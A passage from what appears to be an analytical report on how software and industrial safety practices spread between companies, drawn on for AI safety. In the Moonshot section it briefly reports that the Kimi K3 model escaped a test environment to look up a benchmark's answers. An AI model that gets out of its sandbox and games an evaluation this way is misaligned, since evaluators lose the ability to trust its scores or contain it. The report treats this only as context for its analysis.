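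EMC, a data-storage company that Dell later bought, learned largely from Microsoft's publications, according to a 2012 post on Dell's website by the person who started EMC's product security work in 2002. EMC was a smaller target for attackers than Microsoft, so it had time to see what worked. It began rolling out its own lifecycle in 2006, with activities similar to Microsoft's but adapted to its own culture and its customers' legal obligations. By then it could buy static-analysis tools rather than invent them. It also changed threat modelling by giving developers a library of common threats to check against a diagram of their product. The post credits Microsoft's willingness to document its approach and doesn't mention hiring anyone from Microsoft.

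As Windows became harder to attack, criminals turned to Adobe's Flash Player and Reader, which the company estimated were on about 98% of the world's PCs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Adobe adapted Microsoft's SDL and rolled out its version in 2009 and 2010. Brad Arkin, Adobe's head of product security, told Redmond Magazine that the company wanted to use Microsoft's knowledge "instead of reinventing the wheel", which left more time to put the process into practice. Some developers still needed persuading, and Arkin said in eWeek's *RSA Conference* that Adobe occasionally had higher-ranking people tell them to take part.

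Microsoft also helped Adobe directly. Microsoft's timeline of the SDL dates its collaboration with Adobe and Cisco to between 2009 and 2011, the period of Adobe's rollout. Microsoft's *Security series 2 how to bake security in products and services SDL* also lists the Indian government and a financial-services body among the organisations it worked with. In such a collaboration, employees can stay in their jobs and still explain to another organisation what a manual leaves out.

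When Cisco announced its own secure development lifecycle, the security research firm Securosis warned in *FireStarter* that "sheer inertia" might lead the whole industry to approve the idea without scrutiny. It predicted that personnel departments would soon demand SDL certification without knowing what it meant. Such uncritical adoption is close to what DiMaggio and Powell called imitation.

Itron, which makes electricity meters, based its security programme on the SDL after a customer said it planned to put a remote disconnect switch on every meter. Michael Garrison Stuber, an engineering adviser at Itron, realised that anyone who broke into the network could cut off people's power, according to Threatpost's *Microsoft's SDL Expands Beyond Redmond*. He was also tired of "writing six-figure checks" to consultants who looked for flaws in finished products. The SDL promised to save Itron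 money, an incentive that many AI safety tests don't offer.

### Where Microsoft's security staff went

Window Snyder's move is the best documented. At Microsoft she was responsible for approving the security of Windows Server 2003 and Windows XP Service Pack 2, a major update. She left to found a security company, then joined Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in September 2006 to lead its security work (Naraine, 2006, *Ex-Microsoft Security Strategist Joins Mozilla*).

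Her first plans resembled the SDL. In CRN's *Mozilla's New Security Chief*, she said she wanted to remove old, unused code and give Firefox "fewer entry points", which would reduce its attack surface. But she had co-written *Threat Modeling*, a book Microsoft's publishing arm released in 2004, so Mozilla could have read some of her ideas without hiring her.

Snyder didn't simply reproduce Microsoft's methods at Mozilla. *Open Approaches to Secure Software*, a set of slides from her time there, criticised vendors that found flaws internally and held back the fixes until the next major release. Mozilla shipped such fixes every six to eight weeks. She was unimpressed by automatic code scanning, a central part of the SDL, because none of the roughly 300 warnings from one tool was a real flaw. She also joked that Microsoft took great notes at Mozilla's public design meetings, so some knowledge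 may have flowed from Mozilla to Microsoft too.

One result did improve after she arrived. In September 2006 an update took about eight days to reach 90% of Firefox users, and by the time of her slides it took six. This improvement meets the test of timing but not the others, because Firefox was already updating itself automatically when she joined and there is no comparison with another browser.

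The clearest case of a group move is at Research In Motion (RIM), the maker of BlackBerry phones. RIM began to talk publicly about how it handled security flaws after having said almost nothing about it. Threatpost's *Q&A* suggests this was perhaps largely because its response team was "full of veterans" of the Microsoft Security Response Center, the group that handles reported flaws in Microsoft's products. Adrian Stone, who led RIM's team, had been a senior manager there, according to HITB's *KEYNOTE PANELIST 4*, a conference biography.

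People could be expected to bring openness about flaws to a new employer, since it depends on their judgment of what to tell angry customers and when. A team of former colleagues is also less likely than a lone recruit to give up its habits. But the claim that these hires made RIM more open is a journalist's inference, and RIM might have hired them because it had already decided to be more open.

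Records of other careers show where people moved but not what they changed there. Fortune's *Apple Hires Corporate Security Chief Amid Legal Battle With FBI* (2016) reports that George Stathakopoulos managed product security at Microsoft before moving to Amazon and then Apple, where his job was to protect the company's own systems. Jim Alkove spent 17 years at Microsoft, where his last role was running Windows security, before moving to Nest and then Salesforce, according to World Economic Forum's *Jim Alkove*. Bryan Sullivan worked on the SDL team, and RSA Conference's *Bryan Sullivan* shows that he was a researcher at Adobe before returning to Microsoft. He is the most likely person to have brought the SDL to Adobe, but Adobe was also reading Microsoft's documents and working with its staff.

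Arkin, who ran Adobe's programme, did not come from Microsoft. A biography on SAFECode's website lists earlier jobs at Cigital, @stake and Symantec. Snyder also worked at @stake, a security consultancy, before she joined Microsoft. Naraine credits her with the idea for Microsoft's Blue Hat briefings, where outside hackers explained to employees how they broke into its products. So some of what looks like Microsoft's influence on other companies may have started with consultants who advised many of them, and Microsoft also took in ideas from outside.

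### SAFECode

EMC, Juniper Networks, Microsoft, SAP and Symantec founded SAFECode, a non-profit industry body for software security, in October 2007, according to SAFECode's *Leading Technology Companies Form Industry Group to Advance Software Assurance* (2007). Its members signed confidentiality agreements, the kind of contract that stops people who leave a company from disclosing its methods, so that their current employees could discuss those methods more easily with other members.

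SAFECode published what its members were willing to share more widely. Its first paper, in early 2008, included eight questions it thought buyers should ask a software company. Customers could use them to turn a vague worry into a demand. That October, SAFECode (2008) released a guide to secure development based on methods its members already used. Adobe joined later and supported free training courses for companies of any size.

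Microsoft's staff were prominent in this work. Howard chaired the group on development processes, as he announced in Microsoft's *Introducing SAFECode*, and Lipner later led the organisation. A company that followed the 2008 guide might therefore have been using Microsoft's ideas without knowing it. SAFECode is not a standards body, though it says that governments and industry groups have drawn on its guidance. We cannot tell from this how many companies changed their programming practices.

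### Why individual programmers use security tools

A company can adopt a secure development lifecycle while its programmers ignore the security tools. The survey by Witschey and colleagues found that seeing peers use these tools was the best predictor of using them. It followed 42 interviews with professional developers, in which everyone whose employer required the tools used them. Some others didn't, because only trusted people would use their software. In separate interviews, developers said they rarely learned about tools from colleagues, but that learning this way was effective.

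The researchers turned these ideas into statements, and respondents rated their agreement on a five-point scale. Agreement with thirty-nine statements predicted the use of security tools. For some of these statements, the table shows how much the odds of using the tools rose with each extra point of agreement (the odds ratio).

| Statement (shortened) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| I have seen what others do with security tools | 4.46 |
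| My superiors expect me to use them | 4.37 |
| They are cost-effective | 3.95 |
| They make my job easier | 3.62 |
| People who use them have more prestige here | 3.16 |
| My organisation often holds training on them | 2.65 |
| I learned about them at university | 2.08 |
| My superiors reward me for secure software | 1.84 |
| Security is very important for my software | 1.49 |

For example, if one developer has a 30% chance of using the tools, another who agrees one point more strongly that they have seen others use the tools would have a chance of about 66%. One who instead agrees one point more strongly that security is important would have a chance of only 39%. When Witschey and colleagues put all the factors into one model, seeing others use the tools still had the largest odds ratio of any statement, at 3.69.

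The gap between 4.46 and 4.37 is too small to mean much in a sample of this size, so having a boss who expects people to use the tools predicts their use about as well as having seen others use them. A recruit can show colleagues how a tool works but usually can't tell them to use it.

The sample has serious weaknesses. Managers at the 14 companies chose whom to invite, and of the 194 people there who said whether they used security tools, only 64 ever did. The researchers then advertised on five mailing lists for users of particular tools, offering $15 gift cards. They threw out 313 of the 374 responses because these had been completed in under five minutes, probably by a program.

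As a result, 59 of the 123 tool users in the combined sample came from the mailing lists, but only two of the 132 non-users did. People on such lists have probably seen many others use the tools, which could inflate the 4.46. The relationship doesn't depend on the people from the lists, because the researchers selected the 39 statements using the company sample alone.

Witschey and colleagues suggest that hiring developers with security training may help security tools spread. Their survey supports this only indirectly, because they did not observe any company before and after a hire, and training at work predicted tool use somewhat better than university courses did. Surprisingly, years of experience made no significant difference. In other interviews they cite, experienced developers said they could learn about new tools from interns, who had more time to experiment. A newcomer may not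 need seniority to introduce a tool, provided colleagues see it in use.

### Measuring practice across companies

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is an attempt, begun in 2008, to record what companies do about software security. Black Duck, which sells security products, now publishes it. Assessors interview a company's staff about which security activities on a list the company carries out, and Black Duck pools the anonymous results so that companies can compare themselves with others. The results are closer to a record of actual practice than published policies are, but they still depend heavily on what staff tell the assessors.

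The sixteenth edition, from January 2026, covers 111 organisations with about 223,700 developers and 91,200 applications. According to Black Duck (2026), nearly 30% more organisations than before were producing a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, including those from other suppliers. Automated security checks of computing infrastructure rose by more than 50%, and efforts to help outsiders report flaws grew by more than 40%. Black Duck attributes these changes to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and American government demands.

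The explanation is plausible, since the previous edition had found a 22% rise in bills of materials, which PR Newswire's summary linked to new rules for selling software to the US government. If it is right, a legal deadline can change practices at dozens of companies within a year or two, far faster than recruits could by persuading one employer at a time. But BSIMM has no comparison group of companies not subject to these laws. The percentages are also relative, so a 30% rise could mean going from 20 organisations to 26 or from 60 to 78.

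BSIMM can't show how the average company behaves either. Its members chose to be assessed, and a company that does nothing about security is unlikely to pay for an assessment. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) also describes the model as based on organisations with "successful" security programmes. The data can't show that vulnerabilities fell, because BSIMM counts activities, not flaws or break-ins. A company could add ten activities and still have just as many flaws, which would be a means–ends gap.

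### What hires contributed

EMC, Adobe and Itron attributed their adoption of secure development to attacks, a customer's plans or Microsoft's example, and none of them credited a recruit from Microsoft. This is fairly weak evidence that hiring didn't spread the practices, because several of the accounts come from anniversaries or events where executives were thanking Microsoft, and a manager is more likely to praise a partner's documents in public than to name the people the company poached. Still, much of the method was in print by the end of 2004, before Snyder or Stone joined their new employers.

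Firms still needed people who could use the documents. The founder of EMC's programme joined in 2002 and spent years adapting other companies' methods, and Adobe had Arkin. Both knew enough to decide which parts of Microsoft's process to keep, but Arkin's listed career didn't include Microsoft, and EMC's founder credits Microsoft's publications. The case suggests that a firm adopting another's practices may need a skilled person more than it needs a former employee of that company. An AI company's published testing methods might likewise be enough for a mainstream tech firm that hires a good evaluator from a university.

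Microsoft had security experts before it was under enough pressure to listen to them. Howard's team was giving good advice before Code Red, but the company stopped work on Windows only after customers had started to doubt its products and Gates had begun to champion security. David Weston, who joined Microsoft as a penetration tester and later ran Windows security, wrote that he once thought the company should keep hiring security engineers until security improved. He came to believe that there would never be enough of them and that product engineers had to do much of the work.

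AI safety staff may wait longer for that kind of pressure from customers. Companies hit by Code Red knew they had been hit, and they could threaten to switch to another web server. A business that uses an AI model to answer customers' emails can't easily find out whether the same model could help someone build a weapon, and it has little commercial reason to ask.

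## Publications and free tools that spread a practice without a hire

EMC copied Microsoft's security method from published documents, but it still needed someone who knew enough to adapt them. A good tool can reduce that need. Programmers who read in a manual that they should look for a certain kind of mistake still have to learn how to find it. A program that finds the mistake for them lets them benefit from its developers' skill without having to learn it, and many people can install the program as easily as one.

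Manuals and tools don't convey much judgement. A company that downloads a test of hacking ability gets the tasks and scoring rules, but not the experience needed to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because someone set up the test badly. The company also may not know what score should stop a release. Staff can also lose sight of a practice's purpose, for example by filling in a form only because it exists.

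### Free certificates and browser warnings

HTTPS is the encrypted version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. It stops anyone between a reader and a website, such as the owner of a café's wifi, from reading or altering the traffic. To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a file in which an organisation that browsers trust confirms that the site controls its address. Before 2015, the site's owner usually had to pay for the certificate, install it by hand and remember to replace it before it expired.

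Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service started by people from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan, began issuing free certificates in late 2015. A site owner installs a program on the web server that requests a certificate. Let's Encrypt sends back a code, the program places it at an agreed address on the site, and Let's Encrypt checks that it is there. This shows that the requester controls the site, so Let's Encrypt issues the certificate, originally for 90 days. The program repeats the exchange before the certificate expires, and the owner doesn't need to understand the process.

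Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) report in *Let's Encrypt* that the service had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019. When it announced its billionth certificate in February 2020, it served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff, or roughly 15 million websites per employee, far more than people could reach by changing jobs. By then, 81% of web page loads used HTTPS, up from 58% in June 2017.

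Free certificates made HTTPS cheap, and browser warnings gave website owners a reason to adopt it. From January 2017, Google's Chrome browser displayed "Not secure" beside the address of unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. In July 2018, Google extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. Visitors began asking owners who had never thought about encryption what was wrong with their sites.

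Each measure's contribution is hard to estimate because the two overlapped and there was no comparison group without them. HTTPS was also spreading before either began, and Google had given encrypted sites a small advantage in its search results since 2014. But the case against hiring as the main cause is strong, since most of those 192 million websites were far too small to recruit a security specialist.

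HTTPS protected traffic from eavesdroppers, as intended, but it did less for people who took the padlock in their browser to mean that a site was honest. Criminals can also install free tools, and the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, found that about three-quarters of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS by the end of 2019.

Google could press website owners in this way because so many of their visitors used Chrome. People who write AI safety tools rarely control anything comparable, so a free AI test may spread much more slowly than a free certificate, even if it is just as easy to use.

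### Rust after Mozilla's layoffs

Many of the worst software flaws are memory errors, such as reading from memory that the program has already released. In C and C++, avoiding them depends largely on the programmer's care. Rust, a language sponsored by Mozilla and first released in a stable version in 2015, moves much of this work to the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. The compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and rejects the program if it can't establish that nothing will use the memory after the owner has finished with it. Programmers can bypass some of these checks, but only in sections they mark as unsafe, where a reviewer can see them.

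In August 2020 Mozilla laid off about 250 people, including many who worked on Rust or on software written in it. Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's leading designers, moved to Amazon. In February 2021 Amazon's cloud business, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla founded the Rust Foundation to support the project.

Large firms were adopting or promoting Rust before the layoffs scattered its experts, so the dates don't fit the idea that those experts persuaded their new employers to use it. Amazon released Firecracker, a cloud-computing tool written in Rust, in 2018, and Microsoft's security staff were arguing publicly for the language in July 2019. When Google announced in April 2021 that Android's developers could use Rust in the operating system, it said it had been adding support for 18 months, so the work had begun almost a year before the layoffs. The large firms probably hired Rust's developers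 because they already depended on Rust.

Google has reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the drop in share over those years wasn't merely the result of other kinds of flaw becoming more common. Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. Its engineers had noticed that memory errors were concentrated in new and recently changed code, so they wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust and Kotlin, while the remaining errors in the old code were gradually found and fixed.

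Google was improving its other defences during those years, so Rust can't account for the whole decline. Stronger evidence comes from within Android, where Google estimated in 2025 that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code. Differences in what the code does or how old it is may explain some of that gap, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

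A firm can get this benefit by training its existing developers instead of recruiting Rust programmers. Google surveyed more than 1,000 of its developers who had worked in Rust, and over two-thirds felt confident contributing to a Rust project within two months of starting to learn. Google's Android team also wrote a Rust course for its own engineers and published it for free, so other companies can use it to train their staff.

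Public tools like Rust also complicate comparisons between firms that hire and firms that don't. Suppose Amazon hires a Rust developer who makes the compiler's error messages clearer. Everyone who downloads the next version gets the improvement, including a rival that hired nobody. A difference-in-differences estimate would subtract the rival's gain from Amazon's and might find no effect, even though the hire helped both firms. Such comparisons will therefore tend to understate the effect of recruits who work on public tools.

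### Model cards

Google researchers created the model card, the best-known safety document in AI. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed that every trained model should come with a short document on what it is for, how well it works and where it should not be used. They wanted test results broken down by group, because a model with good average results can still work badly for some people, such as older women. Their examples included a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

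By 2020, Hugging Face was asking developers who shared models on its site for model cards. Margaret Mitchell, first author of the paper that proposed model cards, joined the company in 2021, after Google fired her that February. The practice had therefore reached Hugging Face through the paper before she worked there.

Mitchell's arrival at Hugging Face may still have improved its use of model cards. In December 2022 the company published a guidebook to model cards, which she co-wrote, along with a new template and a tool for filling it in. The timing is consistent with her having had an effect, and the guidebook links her directly to the practice. But there is no comparison site to show what would have happened without her, and Hugging Face presumably hired her partly because it already cared about documentation.

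*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Fewer than half the models on the site had a card, but those that did accounted for about 90% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had something in the section on training, but only 17% had anything on limitations, 15% on evaluation and 2% on environmental impact.

So the format spread widely, but the parts that would warn a user of danger were mostly empty. One likely reason is that Hugging Face's training software drafts a card automatically. It can fill in the training settings, but it leaves the intended uses and limitations for a person to write, and many people never do. Someone who has worked with a model for months may know exactly where it fails, but writing that down takes effort and makes the model look worse.

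The researchers collected the cards in October 2022, two months before the guidebook came out, so the study can't show whether the guidebook helped. They also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more downloads afterwards. If the association is causal, writing a model card brings a visible reward quite soon, which most preventive practices don't.

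Most cards on Hugging Face come from individuals and small teams. The large developers have adopted the format too. Free Systems' *Model Cards* indexes 28 cards from nine companies, including Meta, xAI, Mistral in France, and Moonshot and DeepSeek in China. The cards have also expanded beyond the original idea. The one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is about 28,000 words long.

### Methods and tests that rivals borrowed

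AI companies have also adopted training methods from each other's papers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the method in 2017. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that it began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful to users. Meta, a competitor of both companies, described using RLHF when it released its Llama 2 models in 2023.

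Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, replaces many of the human judgements with a model's own. The model evaluates answers against a written list of principles, and developers train it on the results. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek said it had used the approach and cited Anthropic's paper. Safety practices usually lack such a traceable link, which in this case leads to a paper rather than a person.

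DeepSeek's report presents the method mainly as a way to improve the model's answers to questions whose answers a program can't check. Anthropic had designed it to make a model harmless as well as helpful. A rival can copy the procedure from a paper but still chooses its own list of principles. Both methods spread easily because they made the product better, which dangerous-capability evaluations seldom do.

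Tests do spread, however, when someone publishes them as working software. Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, its free framework for building and running evaluations, in May 2024. Universities have contributed tests of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes one, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The British institute and its American counterpart used it in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

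NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. In a separate exercise, a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. NIST also reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Governments could thus test a foreign company's model with a tool from a university without anyone having to change jobs.

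Companies can use a published test for purposes its makers didn't intend. Z.ai, another Chinese company, ran its GLM-5.3 model on CyberGym, a public benchmark of the ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model scored highest of the models Z.ai tested, and the company delayed releasing the weights (the files needed to run the model) because of the cybersecurity risk. A high score can both help advertise a coding model and be a reason to hold it back, so each company has to decide how to act on it.

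### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

A practice's origin is harder to establish when the company doesn't cite a source. In October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3 that, like K3, outside developers can download and modify. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse.

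Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general data for a middle stage of training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

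To measure the effect, Moonshot used an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model receives the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and gets three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. The table combines the scores that Maier and Constantin report.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
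| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the hacking data reduced the score's increase over K3's from 57.2 points to 47.7, or by about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who can download the model will still succeed with most of the tasks.

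Few companies publish a comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard. Such a comparison is much better evidence of effect than anything available for model cards, and in this case the effect was modest.

In summarizing Moonshot's announcement, Maier names no paper as the source of the idea, but it had been in print for more than a year. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model still had little knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on such material. In August 2025, Anthropic published its own experiment with filtering weapons-related data, and OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered such data when training its open-weight gpt-oss models.

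Moonshot's researchers very likely knew of at least some of this work, but that doesn't prove they took the method from it, because leaving out what you don't want a model to learn is a fairly obvious thing to try. Two differences may explain why the earlier experiments worked better. The earlier researchers filtered the data before the first stage of training. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training added, according to the Kimi announcement, so Moonshot could not remove what K3 had already learned at that stage. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming far more than making a biological weapon does, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model's programming ability.

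Outside pressure may have mattered more than any paper. In July the two government institutes reported that K3's safeguards failed to stop attempted attacks. Constantin writes that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools in the week before the launch, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before then, so the proposed controls probably weren't the cause unless the company knew they were coming.

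Other developers can now copy the principle, but they can't copy the filter by downloading the model, because the weights don't come with a list of the documents Moonshot left out or the rules it used to find them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases that August and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Everyone who uses an open-weight model gets the result of its developer's safety practice, but the practice itself may stay inside the company.

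### What companies withhold

Delaney and colleagues searched for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found 80. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 were about interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. Only nine were about safety evaluations, and none dealt with how to use an AI model safely if it might be working against its developer.

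A company can publish few papers and still do a lot of work. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, so they left out unpublished research and anything a company shared in another form. They note that a company might not publish safety research because it can help a competitor build a better model, have implications for national security, or help people defeat a safeguard. The researchers may also not want to write a paper. These reasons apply more to some topics than to others. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, but a paper on how to resist a certain attack reveals the defense to attackers.

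A broader measure shows companies becoming more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to how they test for risks. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index, which added new questions in 2025 and included some secretive companies for the first time. But companies in both editions also scored lower, with OpenAI down 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* puts Meta's score at 31, down from 60 a year earlier. Some of these companies may have put less effort into the index itself. In 2024 all the companies prepared a report for the researchers, but in 2025 the researchers had to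 gather the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral and Anthropic.

What companies disclose about their tests matters more to the spread of safety practices than the overall score. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish results for both capabilities and risks, but often say little about their methods and give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which would show whether a model had seen the answers. A competitor can learn from such a report that a test exists and how one model did on it, but not how to run the test.

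A recruit could be most useful in filling that gap. Someone who has run the test knows which instructions and settings it needs, and may be free to use much of that knowledge as general skill. If companies keep publishing less about their methods, hiring should become a more important way for safety practices to spread than it was when a rival could read the whole procedure in a paper. This is an inference from the two trends, and nobody has measured it.

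One of the index's lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. Google's score had fallen by six points that year. If the score recovers, his move could explain it, but so could a new disclosure law.

Companies could also share more with each other than they publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report the dangers they find, their near misses and their safeguards to governments, independent experts and other developers. Only governments would receive details of how developers build their models. A developer would receive its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that safety information overlaps with details of how models are built, which also makes it hard to exempt safety information from confidentiality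 agreements.

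## Industry bodies and outside evaluators

Competing companies that want to share more with each other than they publish often set up an industry body, as software firms did with SAFECode. A practice can then reach every member at once without anyone changing jobs. Whether members follow it depends largely on who checks them and what happens to those that don't.

### What an industry body does

Sharing information is the easiest job for an industry body. When one member reports a fault or an attack, the others can check whether they have the same problem. The body can also write common standards for what counts as a proper test or safeguard. Some bodies add peer review, where experts from other member companies visit a member and judge whether it meets the standards. A few can penalise a member that doesn't, by telling its competitors, raising its insurance costs or expelling it.

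Penalties matter because of the free-rider problem, in which a company benefits from other companies' efforts without making its own. Safety is prone to this because companies in the same industry share a reputation. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry, not just the company at fault.

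Suppose ten companies can each spend $10 million on safety, and each company's spending improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $3 million to every one of the ten. If all ten spend, each gains $30 million, or $20 million after costs. A company that spends nothing while the other nine spend gains $27 million. If every company reasons this way, none of them spends anything and each misses out on the $20 million.

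A company with weak safety can gain more from joining an industry body than one with strong safety, because both can show outsiders the same membership. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), call this a "smoke screen". Bad performers may join to hide among good ones, and companies that have joined may stop trying. But a very large company may depend so much on the industry's reputation that it benefits from paying for safety even if others don't.

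### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990. The industry's American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made taking part a condition of membership. This fits Jennifer Nash's finding that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that the public and the government don't trust.

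Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but the codes didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

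King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by using reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency on their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. There were 130 participating firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each factory with others like it:

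relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a factory of that size and type

A firm improved if the average score of its factories, weighted by their size, fell from one year to the next.

Participants began with higher emissions than similar firms outside the programme, as one would expect if weak performers joined to avoid scrutiny. They then improved more slowly than those firms. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, a stricter test, the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, this test could estimate the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. The evidence therefore supports the claim that members improved no faster than non-members, but it is weaker on whether they improved more slowly.

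The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those years. The pace picked up after 1990, but only among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have directed critics' attention to the firms that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate what the programme achieved. The codes also covered more than emissions, and members may have made more progress in other areas, such as accidents.

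The industry replied to the study in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Members later also needed an independent auditor to certify the management system. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that the threat of regulation or pressure from campaigners helps discipline members. He also mentioned a government report that credited his and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care improve.

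King's conclusion comes from comparing programmes, so it doesn't show how much certification reduced pollution in Responsible Care. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that the company has procedures and follows them. Certification can therefore make a company's practice match its policy, but the procedures may still do little to reduce emissions.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

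A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and by the end of the year American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Each company knew that another accident at any plant could close all the others.

About every two years, a team of INPO's permanent employees and experienced people from other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks at each plant. The team watches the control-room crew, follows maintenance jobs, reads records and interviews staff. INPO then grades the plant and discusses the findings with the company's chief executive. The findings are confidential, but the chief executives of all the companies meet every year and learn how their plants compare, which embarrasses those near the bottom.

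Member companies also lend staff to INPO, usually for a year or two. An engineer on loan may help review many plants before returning to their own. This is a planned form of the movement between firms that economists have studied among inventors. A recruit from a competitor may have to persuade a company that never asked for advice on safety, whereas a lent engineer returns to an employer that paid for the experience. The employer still has to use that experience, which GM at first failed to do with managers who returned from NUMMI.

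INPO's grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. The plants' owners insure one another through a jointly owned company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The owners therefore share the cost of an accident at a badly run plant, and a company that neglects safety pays higher premiums even if it has no accidents.

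INPO has the backing of a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO usually didn't need to involve the commission, since a company is more likely to listen to its peers when it knows the regulator could step in.

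American plants have become much more reliable since INPO was founded. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and roughly one a year by the early 1990s. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Rees studied INPO closely and judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

These figures can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and later changes in the electricity market rewarded companies for keeping their reactors running. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, as there were in the chemical industry. INPO's reviews can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity that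 INPO's reviewers and the government's inspectors had both missed, although acid had been eating into the lid of the reactor vessel for several years.

King and Lenox also mention that INPO's task was easier because it had fewer members than the chemical association and government regulation limited competition between them. A power company lost little by showing a visitor from a utility in another state how it ran its control room, because the two companies weren't competing for the same customers.

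### The Frontier Model Forum
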